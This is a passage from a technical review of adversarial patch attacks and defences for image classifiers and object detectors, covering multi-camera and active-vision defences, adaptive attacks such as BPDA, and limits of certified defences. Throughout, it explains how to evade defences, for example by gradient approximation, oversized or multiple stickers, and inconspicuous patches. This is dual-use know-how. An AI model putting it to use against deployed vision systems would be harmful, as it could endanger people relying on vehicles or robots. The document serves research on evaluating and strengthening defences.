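At close range, a patch almost never works when the camera views it from the side. Suppose a robot takes five photographs from within a metre, three of them at angles above 45 degrees, where the patch succeeds 0.19% of the time. An attacker who needs three of the five votes must succeed in at least one of the steep views. The chance of that is at most three times 0.19%, or about 0.6%, however strongly the views are correlated. Such views are therefore valuable even if they aren't independent.

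Between 1 and 3 metres, though, the patch worked best at the steepest viewing angles. The groups may contain different mixtures of objects, which could explain part of the reversal. Either way, a defender can't assume that a steeper angle is always safer.

The photographs also show that simpler tests can make a patch look far more robust to changes in viewpoint than it is. These tests usually simulate a new viewpoint by distorting a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image. For close, steep views, this method predicted a success rate of 59.9%, but the real rate was 0.2%.

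AdvScene builds a 3D model of the scene from photographs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders new views. The attack's overall success rate was 46.0% in these renderings and 45.3% in the real world, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.3% consistency. This figure compares average rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points.

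The system rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 everyday objects. Patches made without EOT had almost no effect outside the view they were optimised for. Strong EOT made patches work over a considerably wider range of views, but even larger transformations brought no consistent gain. Nearly all the benefit for the attacker came from training on changes of perspective, rotation, position and scale, and hardly any from blur or camera noise. Larger patches worked more often, but they too failed at steep angles.

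Tilting the camera sideways hardly weakened the patches, because it rotates the picture without changing their visible area. Moving the camera around the object or away from it weakened them much more. In 28 driving scenes, the effect also depended on the direction of movement, because a car sees roadside signs from one side.

### Patches that fool several cameras at once

These success rates don't measure whether the same patches fool several views together. Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) counted this directly in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*. They placed three cameras in a row, 70 centimetres apart, like cameras across the front of a car, and showed patches on a screen 1 to 2 metres away. The outer cameras saw the screen from about 19 to 35 degrees to the side. Each patch was designed to make the YOLOv3 detector report a person, car, traffic light or stop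 sign that was not there.

Errors in the three camera views were far from independent when patches came from an earlier expectation-over-transformation (EOT) method, which did not model several cameras. These patches fooled at least one camera in 51% of trials. If the cameras had erred independently, all three would have been fooled in at most 1% of trials. But 48% of the "person" patches and 37% of the "car" patches fooled all three cameras, so the rate across the four labels was at least 21%.

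Part of this correlation arises because some patches are more effective than others, and an effective patch tends to fool every camera. This does not help the defender much, because an attacker can test many patches beforehand and use the best one.

Răduţoiu and colleagues then trained patches on three simultaneous renderings, one from each camera's position. These patches fooled at least one camera in 71% of trials. Compared with the earlier method, 11% more patches fooled all three cameras, but the earlier method was still better at producing false detections of people.

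The methods differed more when the patches were rotated further. When Răduţoiu and colleagues rendered the patches on a virtual billboard turned at random angles, the earlier method's rate of fooling all three cameras fell from 48% to 3% for "person" and from 37% to 7% for "car". Patches trained for three cameras did better than the earlier method for all four labels on the billboard, but for only two on a T-shirt, which had not appeared in their training. Attackers can therefore make errors in different views more correlated, but mainly for surfaces and angles they anticipated.

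The experiment measured false objects and used patches shown on a screen. Hiding an object from several cameras may be harder. Tarchoun and colleagues note that if one clear view is enough to detect the object, the patch has to work in every view.

### Where EAD's gains come from

Wu and colleagues added EAD's components one at a time, and this ablation bears most directly on what extra views contribute. The table shows success rates for impersonation attacks with adversarial glasses. The attacks include EOT, the view-robust 3DAdv, and GenAP, which makes its patterns with an image generator but does not optimise them for changes of viewpoint.

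| System | EOT | GenAP | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view, no defence | 100% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Average over random viewpoints | 5.1% | 8.3% | 76.8% |
| Learned combination of random viewpoints | 18.6% | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Learned combination and learned movement | 4.1% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| The same, trained with random patches | 3.1% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

MIM, an attack optimised for a single view, gave similar results to EOT. Its success rate was 4.2% under averaging, 18.1% with the learned combination and 4.1% for the full system.

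**Averaging over random viewpoints** isolates the effect of extra images, because it uses the original face-recognition network without further training. It defeats three of the four attacks almost completely, as Lu and colleagues would have expected in 2017, but fails about three times in four against 3DAdv. The camera moves only slightly beyond the range the attacker optimised the glasses for, so the patch has a similar effect in most of the images.

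Learning to combine the views, instead of averaging them, cuts 3DAdv's success rate from 77% to 31%, with the viewpoints still chosen at random. The images therefore contained evidence of the wearer's identity that averaging did not use. Because most of the face is visible in every image, errors can be highly correlated under one way of combining views and much less correlated under another.

The same step raised the success rates of the three easier attacks from 4–8% to 18–22%. A plausible reason is that a learned combination can give too much weight to one misleading view, while an average weights all views equally. Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

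Learning where to move lowers the rate for 3DAdv to 11% and restores the performance lost against the other attacks. The network that combines the images also keeps training during this step, so the improvement may not come entirely from the movement. In a separate test, however, Wu and colleagues kept the trained networks and replaced only the chosen movements with random ones. Random movement did not remove the patch's effect, even with more steps, so the choice of viewpoint seems to matter.

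Adding random patches to the training data lowers the rate from 11% to 7%, but this difference is about four pairs of faces and could be due to chance.

3DAdv's success rate against the undefended network is uncertain. The ablation and a separate test of patch sizes both give 98%, but the paper's main comparison gives 89% for this impersonation attack and 98% for dodging. The main comparison has probably swapped the two figures, because the test of patch sizes has them the other way round. Averaging reduced the success rate by 21 percentage points if 98% is right, or 12 if 89% is. The later steps don't depend on which figure is right.

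Wu and colleagues' ablation lacks an important control, the same combining network trained on several copies of a single image. Without it, the fall from 77% to 31% could come partly from the extra training, which may have taught the network to rely less on the area around the eyes. If copies of one image worked nearly as well, the new viewpoints would explain little of the fall.

### When extra views help

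Extra views clearly help against a patch optimised for one view or only for two-dimensional transformations. They also help when the camera can reach positions where the patch appears too slanted or too small to work but the object is still recognisable.

Against a patch that works throughout the camera's range, a plain vote or average over the images helps little and may do harm. Further gains require a better way to combine the images or choose the viewpoints. Additional images from nearly the same position help least because they share a background, lighting and view of the patch.

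Using different networks may also reduce the correlation. Yuan and Zhang found that two detectors were vulnerable from different positions even when tested on the same patch in the same scenes. An attacker could still optimise one patch against both, as Brown and colleagues did with several classifiers in 2017.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the independence of real viewpoints by printing a hundred or more patches, fixing each to an object and photographing it from the same grid of positions. They would also need photographs of the objects without patches, to exclude viewpoints where the classifier fails anyway. They should optimize some patches for a single view, some with EOT on flat images, and some over the camera's full range in three dimensions.

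The main result would be the number of views in which each patch succeeds. If patches succeed in 30% of photographs and the views are independent, about 17% of patches should succeed in none of five views and about 0.2% should succeed in all five. If instead 70% succeed in none and 30% succeed in all five, a vote across the views is no better than a single view. The researchers could also calculate how the correlation between two views falls as the distance or angle between them grows, which would show how far a camera has to move to provide independent evidence.

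The number of patches matters more than the number of photographs. AdvScene's roughly 2,100 real photographs come with camera positions, so they could already show how errors cluster within a scene. But they cover only seven patches on seven objects, too few to estimate how much patches differ.

To separate the value of new viewpoints from the value of training, an experiment should train the same combining network separately on four kinds of input: four copies of one photograph, four photographs from one position, four from random positions, and four from chosen positions. Each version should receive the same total training and be tested on new objects and new patches. Comparing the copies with the photographs from one position would show the benefit of averaging out camera noise. Comparing one position with random positions would show what new viewpoints add, and comparing random with chosen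 positions would show whether choosing the viewpoints helps.

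## Do the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Most of the results so far for PatchZero, EAD and other uncertified defences come from patches optimised against the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise a patch against the classifier and the defence together. Certified accuracy already accounts for such patches, but the accuracy of an uncertified defence may fall sharply.

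Wu and colleagues argue that passive defences are built on assumptions about the attacker, which leaves them open to attacks that break those assumptions. But an active defence's camera policy is also a neural network, so an attacker with its weights can try to exploit it.

### What the evaluators ask for

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Researchers responded by testing their own new defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

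Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had passed adaptive tests in their original papers. Most added no robustness. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The thirteen defences dealt with small perturbations, not patches, so the lesson for patch defences is about how to test them.

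Their main advice is to include the whole defence in the optimisation if possible, and otherwise to attack the one or two components it depends on. A higher value of the attacker's loss should also always mean a stronger attack. If gradients give no useful direction, the evaluator should try attacks that need only the system's outputs.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tests its defence against adaptive attacks, but calls an attacker who doesn't know the defence "weaker but more realistic". However, an attacker may not need to know exactly which defence is in use. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a patch detector and an attack optimised to evade it. Patches from this attack also lowered the detection rates of two other detectors, Jedi and Themis, well below what their own papers had reported for adaptive attacks.

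### How a weak defence can look strong

A defence can stop a gradient-based attack without making the classifier more robust. PatchZero shows how. If $q$ is the detector's probability that a pixel is unaltered, $x'$ the pixel's value and $\mu$ the average colour that replaces suspect pixels, the classifier receives

$$z = h(q)\,x' + \big(1-h(q)\big)\,\mu$$

where $h(q)$ is 1 if $q \ge 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. For a single pixel considered on its own, the effect of a small change in $x'$ is

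$$\frac{dz}{dx'} = h(q) + h'(q)\,(x'-\mu)\,\frac{dq}{dx'}$$

The function $h$ is flat except where it jumps, so $h'(q)$ is zero almost everywhere. If the detector has flagged the pixel, $h(q)$ is also zero, and so is the whole derivative. The attacker's search then stops at its starting point and the defence looks perfect, even if a slight change to the pattern would have raised $q$ above 0.5.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets around this problem. The attacker runs the real defence to get the prediction, but computes the gradient with a smooth function in place of the step that blocks it. Setting $h'(q)=1$ in the formula leaves $(x'-\mu)\,dq/dx'$ for a flagged pixel, which the attacker can use to make the detector miss that pixel. If a defence only cleans up the image, the attacker can often succeed by computing the gradient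 as if the cleaning had changed nothing.

Randomness can also make gradients unhelpful, because each run of the defence gives a different one. The attacker can average the gradients over many runs, which is EOT applied to the defence's random choices instead of the camera's position. A long chain of computations is harder for the attacker to handle, because the gradient can become tiny or huge. If each step halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of 16 after 4 steps and 65,536 after 16. If each step doubles it, it grows by the same factors.

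Comparing an adaptive attack with an ordinary one can show that the adaptive attack is too weak. An attacker who knows the defence can still use a patch made without that knowledge, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least as often as the best ordinary one. If an adaptive attack succeeds less often, its search missed patches already known to work.

### Two early defences that failed

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested Hayes's watermarking defence and *Local Gradients Smoothing*, both of which clean the image before the classifier sees it. They broke both with simple white-box attacks that included the cleaning step in the patch's optimisation. In response, they developed the first certified patch defence, which Levine and Feizi soon improved on.

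*Local Gradients Smoothing* looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can add a loss term that penalises such differences. The resulting patch is smooth, and the defence does not change it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give this as the reason the defence is easy to bypass.

### Adaptive attacks on 3D objects

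Yang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on REIN-EAD and on the defences they compared it with. The table shows attack success rates in their test with scanned 3D objects.

| Defence | Ordinary attack (EOT) | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 100% |
| *Local Gradients Smoothing* | 61.9% | 93.5% |
| PAD | 27.1% | 90.5% |
| PatchZero | 5.3% | 80.7% |
| DOA | 6.5% | 59.8% |
| *Segment and Complete* | 9.5% | 57.0% |
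| DIFFender | 54.7% | 45.1% |
| REIN-EAD | 4.2% | 29.0% |

PatchZero and REIN-EAD perform almost equally well under the ordinary attack but differ by more than 50 percentage points under the adaptive one. The case for moving the camera therefore depends heavily on the adaptive results. Even so, attacks on REIN-EAD succeed seven times as often when they take account of the defence. Yang and colleagues report a headline 95% reduction in attack success, but the reduction is 71% under the adaptive attack.

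Two rows suggest that the attacks varied in quality. DIFFender appears to do better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one, but a defence can't do better in the worst case against an attacker who knows how it works. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, whose randomness makes gradients noisy, so the adaptive attack probably did poorly at finding effective patches.

DOA's jump from 6.5% to 59.8% is also odd, because DOA consists only of retrained weights, and an attack that uses those weights is already adaptive. In the face-recognition test, the ordinary 3DAdv attack and the BPDA attack had identical success rates against DOA, as one would expect. The gap with 3D objects may arise because Yang and colleagues computed the ordinary patches against the original network. The 6.5% would then show only that patches made for one network transfer poorly to another.

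### Adaptive attacks on face recognition

For faces, Yang and colleagues report each defence's worst result over a series of attacks. PatchZero, trained on EOT patches, failed in 99% of impersonation attempts and 98% of dodging attempts. DOA failed in 97% and 96%, EAD in 9.4% and 22.1%, and REIN-EAD in 7.4% and 14.4%.

A full attack on an active defence has to account for the images, the belief that summarises them, and the camera's path, which the patch can change. Yang and colleagues tried four ways of doing this.

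- **Random camera path.** The attacker ignores the policy model and optimises the patch for camera movements drawn evenly from the permitted range.
- **Corrupted belief.** The attacker pushes the belief as far as possible from what it would be without a patch, again using random movements.
- **Frozen camera.** The attacker looks for a patch that causes a wrong answer and also makes the policy keep the camera still.
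- **True gradients.** The attacker follows the gradient through the entire sequence of images, predictions and movements.

The next table compares their success rates with those of the ordinary 3DAdv attack.

| Attack | EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3DAdv | 7.2% | 7.4% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Random camera path | 8.3% | 4.2% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
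| Corrupted belief | 1.0% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Frozen camera | 9.4% | 2.2% | 16.8% | 2.1% |
| True gradients | 7.3% | not run | 15.8% | not run |

Every adaptive attack on REIN-EAD did worse than the ordinary attack. The most effective one, which used a random camera path, succeeded only about 60% as often. These results are as consistent with weak attacks as with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that REIN-EAD "maintains its robustness", so they are little evidence of how it would fare against a competent attacker.

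### Why the attacks on REIN-EAD may have been weak

Using true gradients over a sequence of four steps takes nearly 90 gigabytes of memory, because the computer has to store every intermediate result. Yang and colleagues reduced the memory needed by storing only some results and recomputing the rest, which was enough to attack EAD's four steps but not REIN-EAD's sixteen.

Even against EAD, both kinds of attack did worse with true gradients than with the random-path approximation. Yang and colleagues suggest that vanishing or exploding gradients are the cause. If so, EAD resists the more exact attack partly because gradient-based search works poorly against it, and the gradient problem is likely to be worse over 16 steps.

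The ablation results support the same conclusion. They compare a version of EAD trained without patches before and after the change to multi-step planning. The change lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 15.6% to 6.4%, but the ordinary 3DAdv attack's rate rose from 11.3% to 12.8%. If the system had really become harder to fool, both rates should have fallen, so planning over several steps may mainly have made the adaptive attack harder to optimise.

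The random-path attack is also harder than it needs to be, because the patch has to work on average over any path the camera might take. A real attacker needs it to work only on the path the camera actually takes. For 3D objects the camera may swing 90 degrees to either side, so many random views barely show the patch. This was the only adaptive attack that Yang and colleagues ran on REIN-EAD in the 3D test, and it still reached 29%.

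There may also be a mistake in the frozen-camera attack. As printed, its formula adds the size of the camera's movement to a quantity that the attacker maximises:

$$\max_p\; L(\hat y, y) + c\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the movement and $c$ is a positive constant. The attacker would have to subtract the second term to keep the camera still. The printed sign may only be a misprint, but if the code has the same sign, the attack encouraged the movement it was supposed to prevent.

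The attacks on faces used 3DAdv's settings, with 150 optimisation steps and 10 random samples at each step. Ten samples are few when each is a path of up to 16 positions. Each test also used only about 100 face pairs, so with sampling error alone, REIN-EAD's 7.4% could reflect a true rate of roughly 4% to 14%, and its 14.4% a true rate of roughly 9% to 23%.

Yang and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it. That is normal in this field, and their appendix gives far more detail than most. But Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had mostly tested them in good faith too.

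### A benchmark for object detectors

Zheng and colleagues, who had no defence of their own to promote, compared 11 existing defences for object detectors, using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images with patches. Most of their tests used patches optimised against the detector alone. These patches reduced the average precision for detecting people to a mean of 30.7%. Three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. PAD took 32 seconds per image, while NutNet took 0.07.

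They also found that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to how well it works. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose accuracy was only average. Ranking defences only by how many patches they find may therefore give the wrong order.

Adaptive attacks changed the ranking of the defences. *Segment and Complete* was easy to bypass and NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, while PAD's performance fell only a little. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its use of Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides images into objects. PAD compares the meaning of different regions, and an attacker has difficulty using gradients through this process to optimise a patch.

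That is a reason for suspicion by the evaluators' standards. PAD may be robust, or the attack may have lacked a usable gradient. An adaptive attack on PAD succeeded 90.5% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one concerns people in street photographs and the other scanned objects with large patches. But together they make it unsafe to conclude that PAD survived the benchmark because it is robust. The same caution applies to DIFFender, whose resistance Zheng and colleagues attribute to randomness.

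They offer a more convincing explanation for Jedi and another defence, Zmask. Jedi detects high entropy and Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the network. Both features seem to help make a patch effective, so an attacker who suppresses them gets a weaker patch. The defences would then limit how effective a patch can be, instead of making an effective one harder to find. It is uncertain how much weaker the patch becomes, because the patches in *SpaNN* evaded Jedi without having been designed to.

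Defenders can also respond to new attacks by retraining. After Zheng and colleagues retrained *Segment and Complete* on their dataset, average precision under AdvCloak, an attack not in the training data, rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. But the AdvCloak patches targeted only the detector, not the defence. When Lee and colleagues made new patches against their own retrained detector, most of its apparent gain disappeared.

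### Patches designed not to stand out

An attacker can defeat several defences at once by avoiding the signs they all rely on. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, optimised patches that people would not notice and saliency maps would not highlight. Their attack first chooses a place that matters to the classifier's decision but has enough texture to hide changes. It starts from the original pixels there and changes all three colour channels by a common gradient, so the pixels mostly get lighter or darker without changing hue. The loss also penalises changes where people would notice them.

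In a user study, 28 participants picked out the altered image in 4.2% of comparisons, compared with 94.5% for a simpler low-contrast patch. The classifier's point of highest attention lay outside the patch in 54% of images for ResNet-50 and in 72% to 81% for the other three networks.

Dutta and Zhang then tested six defences on ImageNet, using patches that covered 14% of the image and were meant to make the classifier output "toaster". They optimised the patches against an undefended ResNet-50, so the attack was adaptive only in the loose sense that it was designed to avoid conspicuous patches. The low-contrast patch in the table could change each pixel by at most 16/255, about 6% of the full range.

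| Defence | Patch of Brown and colleagues | Patch of Karmon and colleagues | Low-contrast patch | *IAP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| *Segment and Complete* | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Hayes's watermarking | 1.4% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

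A defence that stops nearly all conspicuous patches may stop almost no inconspicuous ones. Even the simple low-contrast patch defeats Jujutsu and the two diffusion-based defences, DIFFender and DiffPAD. Jedi does best against *IAP*, possibly because the attack tends to place patches in textured areas, which already have high entropy and which Jedi may remove along with the patch.

Not all of these results refute the defences' claims. Jujutsu claims to stop universal patches covering 5% to 7% of the image, while *IAP* makes a separate, larger patch for each image. *IAP* needs the extra area to hide its changes. Its success rate against an undefended Swin Transformer fell from 99.4% with patches covering 14% of the image to 72.2% with patches covering 2%.

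The invisible version is also mainly a threat to systems that receive image files. Dutta and Zhang printed some patches, which caused a wrong label in 70% of photographs, but these started from an ordinary sticker design and were not tested against a defence. Nobody has tested *IAP* against a system that moves its camera, such as EAD or REIN-EAD. An invisible patch would have no special advantage against these systems, since they don't try to locate patches.

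### The reply from certified defences

Most of this argument doesn't apply to certified defences. PatchCleanser's proof holds whatever the attacker knows, so no future attack within the threat model can lower its certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues accept that certified defences prevent adaptive attacks in this sense.

Their benchmark nevertheless ranks certified defences below the best empirical ones. With one patch and the YOLOv3 detector, NutNet and PAD had an average precision of about 87%, compared with 69% for the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard. The patches came from one ordinary attack, so the comparison measures performance against an attacker who ignores the defence, which is the case where a proof is least useful. A defender who expects adaptive attacks would want to compare the certified figure with the empirical defences' worst results,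 which keep changing as attacks improve.

Testing is still useful for certified defences. A proof may not match the procedure that the system follows, as with CertMask's voting rule, and an attack can expose the mismatch. Performance can also vary above the guaranteed minimum. In *SpaNN*, ObjectSeeker's detection rate depended on the attack, even though its masks don't depend on the patch's appearance.

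An attacker can also use an attack that the threat model excludes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the "Shadow Attack" on certified defences against small perturbations. It changes an image by more than the certified limit, but in a way that people don't notice, and the system then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate is still valid, because it guarantees only that small changes to the altered image won't change the label. A patch larger than the assumed size could similarly lead MRCert to certify a wrong label, because MRCert issues certificates for the images it receives.

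### A test that would settle the standing of active defences

EAD and REIN-EAD have no proof of robustness, so confidence in them depends on attacks by people with no stake in the outcome. An independent team could start with the published code and fix the patch's size and the camera's limits in advance. It should include every known ordinary patch in the attack and keep whichever patch works best for each object. This step is enough to ensure that the adaptive attack does at least as well as the ordinary ones.

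The team could then attack the camera's actual path without computing gradients through the policy. It would run the system on a patched object, record where the camera goes, and optimise the patch for those positions. Since the new patch may change the path, the team would repeat these steps until both the patch and the path stop changing. With the path fixed, REIN-EAD's transformer can process all 16 images together, so the gradient does not have to pass through a chain of 16 movements. The team should also run attacks that use only the system's final output, in case the remaining gradients are misleading.

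The evaluation should also attack versions of the defence with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, increasing the number of attack optimisation steps until the success rate stops rising. If the longer versions resist ordinary patches no better but are much harder to attack adaptively, the attack's optimisation is probably failing. It should also run the same attacks on a version with random camera movements, to show whether the learned policy helps the defence or gives the attacker something extra to exploit.

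Testing on 1,000 pairs of faces instead of 100 would reduce the sampling error on a 10% attack success rate to about two percentage points. If attacks that defeat PatchZero almost every time still succeeded against REIN-EAD only about 10% of the time, its advantage would be hard to dispute. If their success rate rose towards the 77% that 3DAdv achieved against a plain average over random views, most of the reported advantage would have come from the difficulty of attacking the system.

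## Do real attacks match what the defences assume?

PatchCleanser's certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, but only for one patch of the assumed size or smaller. An attacker can get outside that guarantee by printing a bigger sticker, cutting it into an odd shape, putting up several, or covering the whole object with a pattern. Xiang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the defence.

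A patch one pixel wider than the defence assumes is enough to void the proof. With 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the first mask hides columns 0 to 63 and the second hides columns 33 to 96. If a 33-pixel patch covers columns 32 to 64, each of these masks leaves one column of it visible. One visible column may be too little to fool the classifier, but the proof no longer rules out a successful attack.

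### Size and distance

The attacker chooses a sticker's width in centimetres, while the defender assumes a width in pixels. In a simple camera model, a sticker of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears

$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

pixels wide, where $f$ depends on the lens and the size of the image. A 32 by 32 patch fills 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 2.0%. At half the distance the same sticker measures 64 by 64 pixels and fills 8.2%. If the defender assumes a width of $p$ pixels, the certificate therefore covers this sticker only from distances of at least $fW/p$.

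The table applies this to a sticker that appears 32 pixels wide at 10 metres. The last column gives the certified ImageNet accuracy that Xiang and colleagues measured with PatchCleanser set up for each size.

| Patch width | Share of the image | Distance | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels | 1% | 14 m | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 10 m | 62.1% |
| 39 pixels | 3% | 8 m | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 5 m | 46.1% |
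| 112 pixels | 25% | 3 m | 20.5% |

If the system classifies the whole camera image, the defender has to choose the size for the shortest distance at which the classification still matters. The figures are probably too favourable for long distances, because the main object in an ImageNet photograph usually fills much of the picture. A distant road sign may be smaller than a single mask, which would then hide it completely.

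Many systems first crop the image to the object and rescale the crop to a fixed size. The sticker and the object grow together in the image as the camera approaches, so the sticker's share of the crop stays roughly constant. In a crop 224 pixels wide, 32 pixels is one seventh of the width, or 8.6 centimetres on a sign 60 centimetres wide. A sticker half as wide as the sign fills a quarter of the crop at any distance.

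Cropping lets the defender base the assumed patch size on the size of the object instead of its distance from the camera, but the crop has to be accurate. If the box around the sign is 20% too narrow, a 32-pixel patch becomes 40 pixels wide when the crop is resized. The patch may also affect the network that draws the box, and the classifier's certificate doesn't cover that network.

A safety margin lowers certified accuracy but has little effect on clean accuracy. Assuming a patch twice as wide as the real one lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 62.1% to 46.1%. The number of masks stays at 36, but each grows from 64 to 90 pixels wide, so the classifier may have to recognise an object with 32% of the image hidden instead of 16%. Clean accuracy stays above 80% even for 112-pixel patches, but falls to 0.1% at 192 pixels. Voting defences tolerate a smaller margin, because the certified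 accuracy of (de)randomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet reaches zero at 96 pixels.

### Odd shapes and several stickers

A defender using a square mask has to size it for the smallest upright square that encloses the patch, whatever the patch's area. A round sticker 32 pixels across fits under a mask for a 32-pixel square. A 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees is 45.3 pixels from corner to corner, so the defender has to assume a 46-pixel square. A strip of 8 by 128 pixels has the same area as the 32-pixel square but requires assuming a 128-pixel square.

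PatchCleanser can instead use masks of several shapes. Six shapes, ranging from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, cover every upright rectangle of up to 1% of the image. For example, a rectangle 10 pixels high can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12 by 83 shape. This protection lowered certified accuracy by 18 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, but by only 5 points on ImageNette, which has ten.

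Several patches are harder to defend against than one because the defender has to mask them all at once. For $K$ patches, every mask in the original procedure becomes a combination of $K$ masks, and an image is certified only if the classifier predicts the right label under every combination of $2K$ masks. With 36 masks, the first round grows from 36 predictions for one patch to 666 for two and 66,711 for four. At PatchCleanser's measured speed, this round would take roughly 12 seconds per image for two patches and 20 minutes for four. Zhou and colleagues describe how MRCert could handle any number of patches under the same $2K$ condition, but leave the proof and implementation to future work.

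Attacks with several stickers are practical. All 90 photographed road signs that Zhao and Stamm used carried multiple black and white stickers, so a one-patch certificate would not have applied to them.

### Detecting an unknown number of patches

*SpaNN* detects attacks without counting patches, but it doesn't recover the correct label. It adds up the activity at each position in the classifier's first layer. It then keeps only the positions above a threshold and groups neighbouring ones into clusters, repeating this for 20 thresholds from zero to 95% of the highest activity. A small neural network receives four curves, which show how the number of active positions, the number of clusters and two measures of the clusters' spread change with the threshold. The curves change shape in a similar way whether there is one patch or four.

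The small network trained only on images with one patch. The table shows how often each detector correctly told clean ImageNet images from attacked ones, counting only attacks that fooled the ResNet-50 classifier. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Patch detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpaNN* | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
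| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Themis can miss an attack when its assumption about the number of patches is wrong. It covers one suspicious region at a time and raises an alarm if the label changes. When there are two patches, the uncovered one can keep the wrong label in place, so Themis raises no alarm.

Each patch in this test measured 32 by 32 pixels, so four patches covered 8% of the image. The test therefore shows that *SpaNN* can handle additional patches of this size, but not that it can find four smaller patches with the total area of one. The patches were also in mirrored positions, which a real attacker need not copy.

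A version of *SpaNN* trained on random curves instead of patches still scored 94% to 95% on ImageNet when the test included failed attacks. *SpaNN* thus depends only slightly on training with the right attack, though it needs retraining for each dataset and classifier.

In *SpaNN*'s tests with object detectors, two patches together covered the same area as one. Accuracy rose from 90.2% with one patch to 95.1% with two on photographs of pedestrians, and from 86.1% to 91.2% on the more varied PASCAL VOC images. The only adaptive attack also targeted an object detector and used a single patch. As the attacker put more weight on evading *SpaNN*, the patch lost its effect on the object detector faster than *SpaNN* lost its ability to find the patch. It is unknown whether the same holds for classifiers or for several patches.

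Other learned defences try to cover more shapes by collecting examples. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) searches parts of an image for close matches to a database of square, round, triangular and realistic-looking patches. It can still match a patch with an unusual outline, but might miss one whose pattern is unfamiliar enough. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that a model trained on patches may be vulnerable to shapes and arrangements missing from its training data.

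### Patterns that cover a whole surface

Some attacks spread an adversarial pattern over clothing, so a defence has no single patch to find. AdvTexture repeats a pattern over a whole T-shirt so that it works from every side, and AdvCaT makes camouflage clothing from a few colours. Masking all of the clothing would hide most of the person, and moving the camera around the wearer doesn't reveal a side without the pattern.

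*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* proposes Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) for such cases. ASD uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into fine, medium and coarse detail while recording where each detail occurs. It blurs any region where the detail is unusually strong at any scale, then passes the image to a network adversarially trained against small perturbations.

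Nearly all the tests are on person detectors. The table gives average precision for one of them, Faster R-CNN, under adaptive attacks. AdvPatch digitally adds a flat patch to the person in a photograph, and AdvTshirt digitally adds a larger patch that bends with the shirt. The two clothing attacks use rendered 3D people.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
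| Adversarial training alone | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| With NAPGuard | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| With *Local Gradients Smoothing* | 63.3% | 35.4% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| With ASD | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |
| ASD without adversarial training | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |

NAPGuard, which looks for patches, helps against AdvPatch but hardly at all against either kind of clothing. ASD helps much more, but without adversarial training it also fails against clothing.

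The argument for combining the two has a gap. The paper proves that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no detail value at level $i$ changes by more than $2^i\varepsilon$. It concludes that an attacker who keeps the detail weak is limited to small pixel changes, which adversarial training can handle. That is the converse of what it proved, and it is false. For a block of four pixels with grey values $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, the three detail values are

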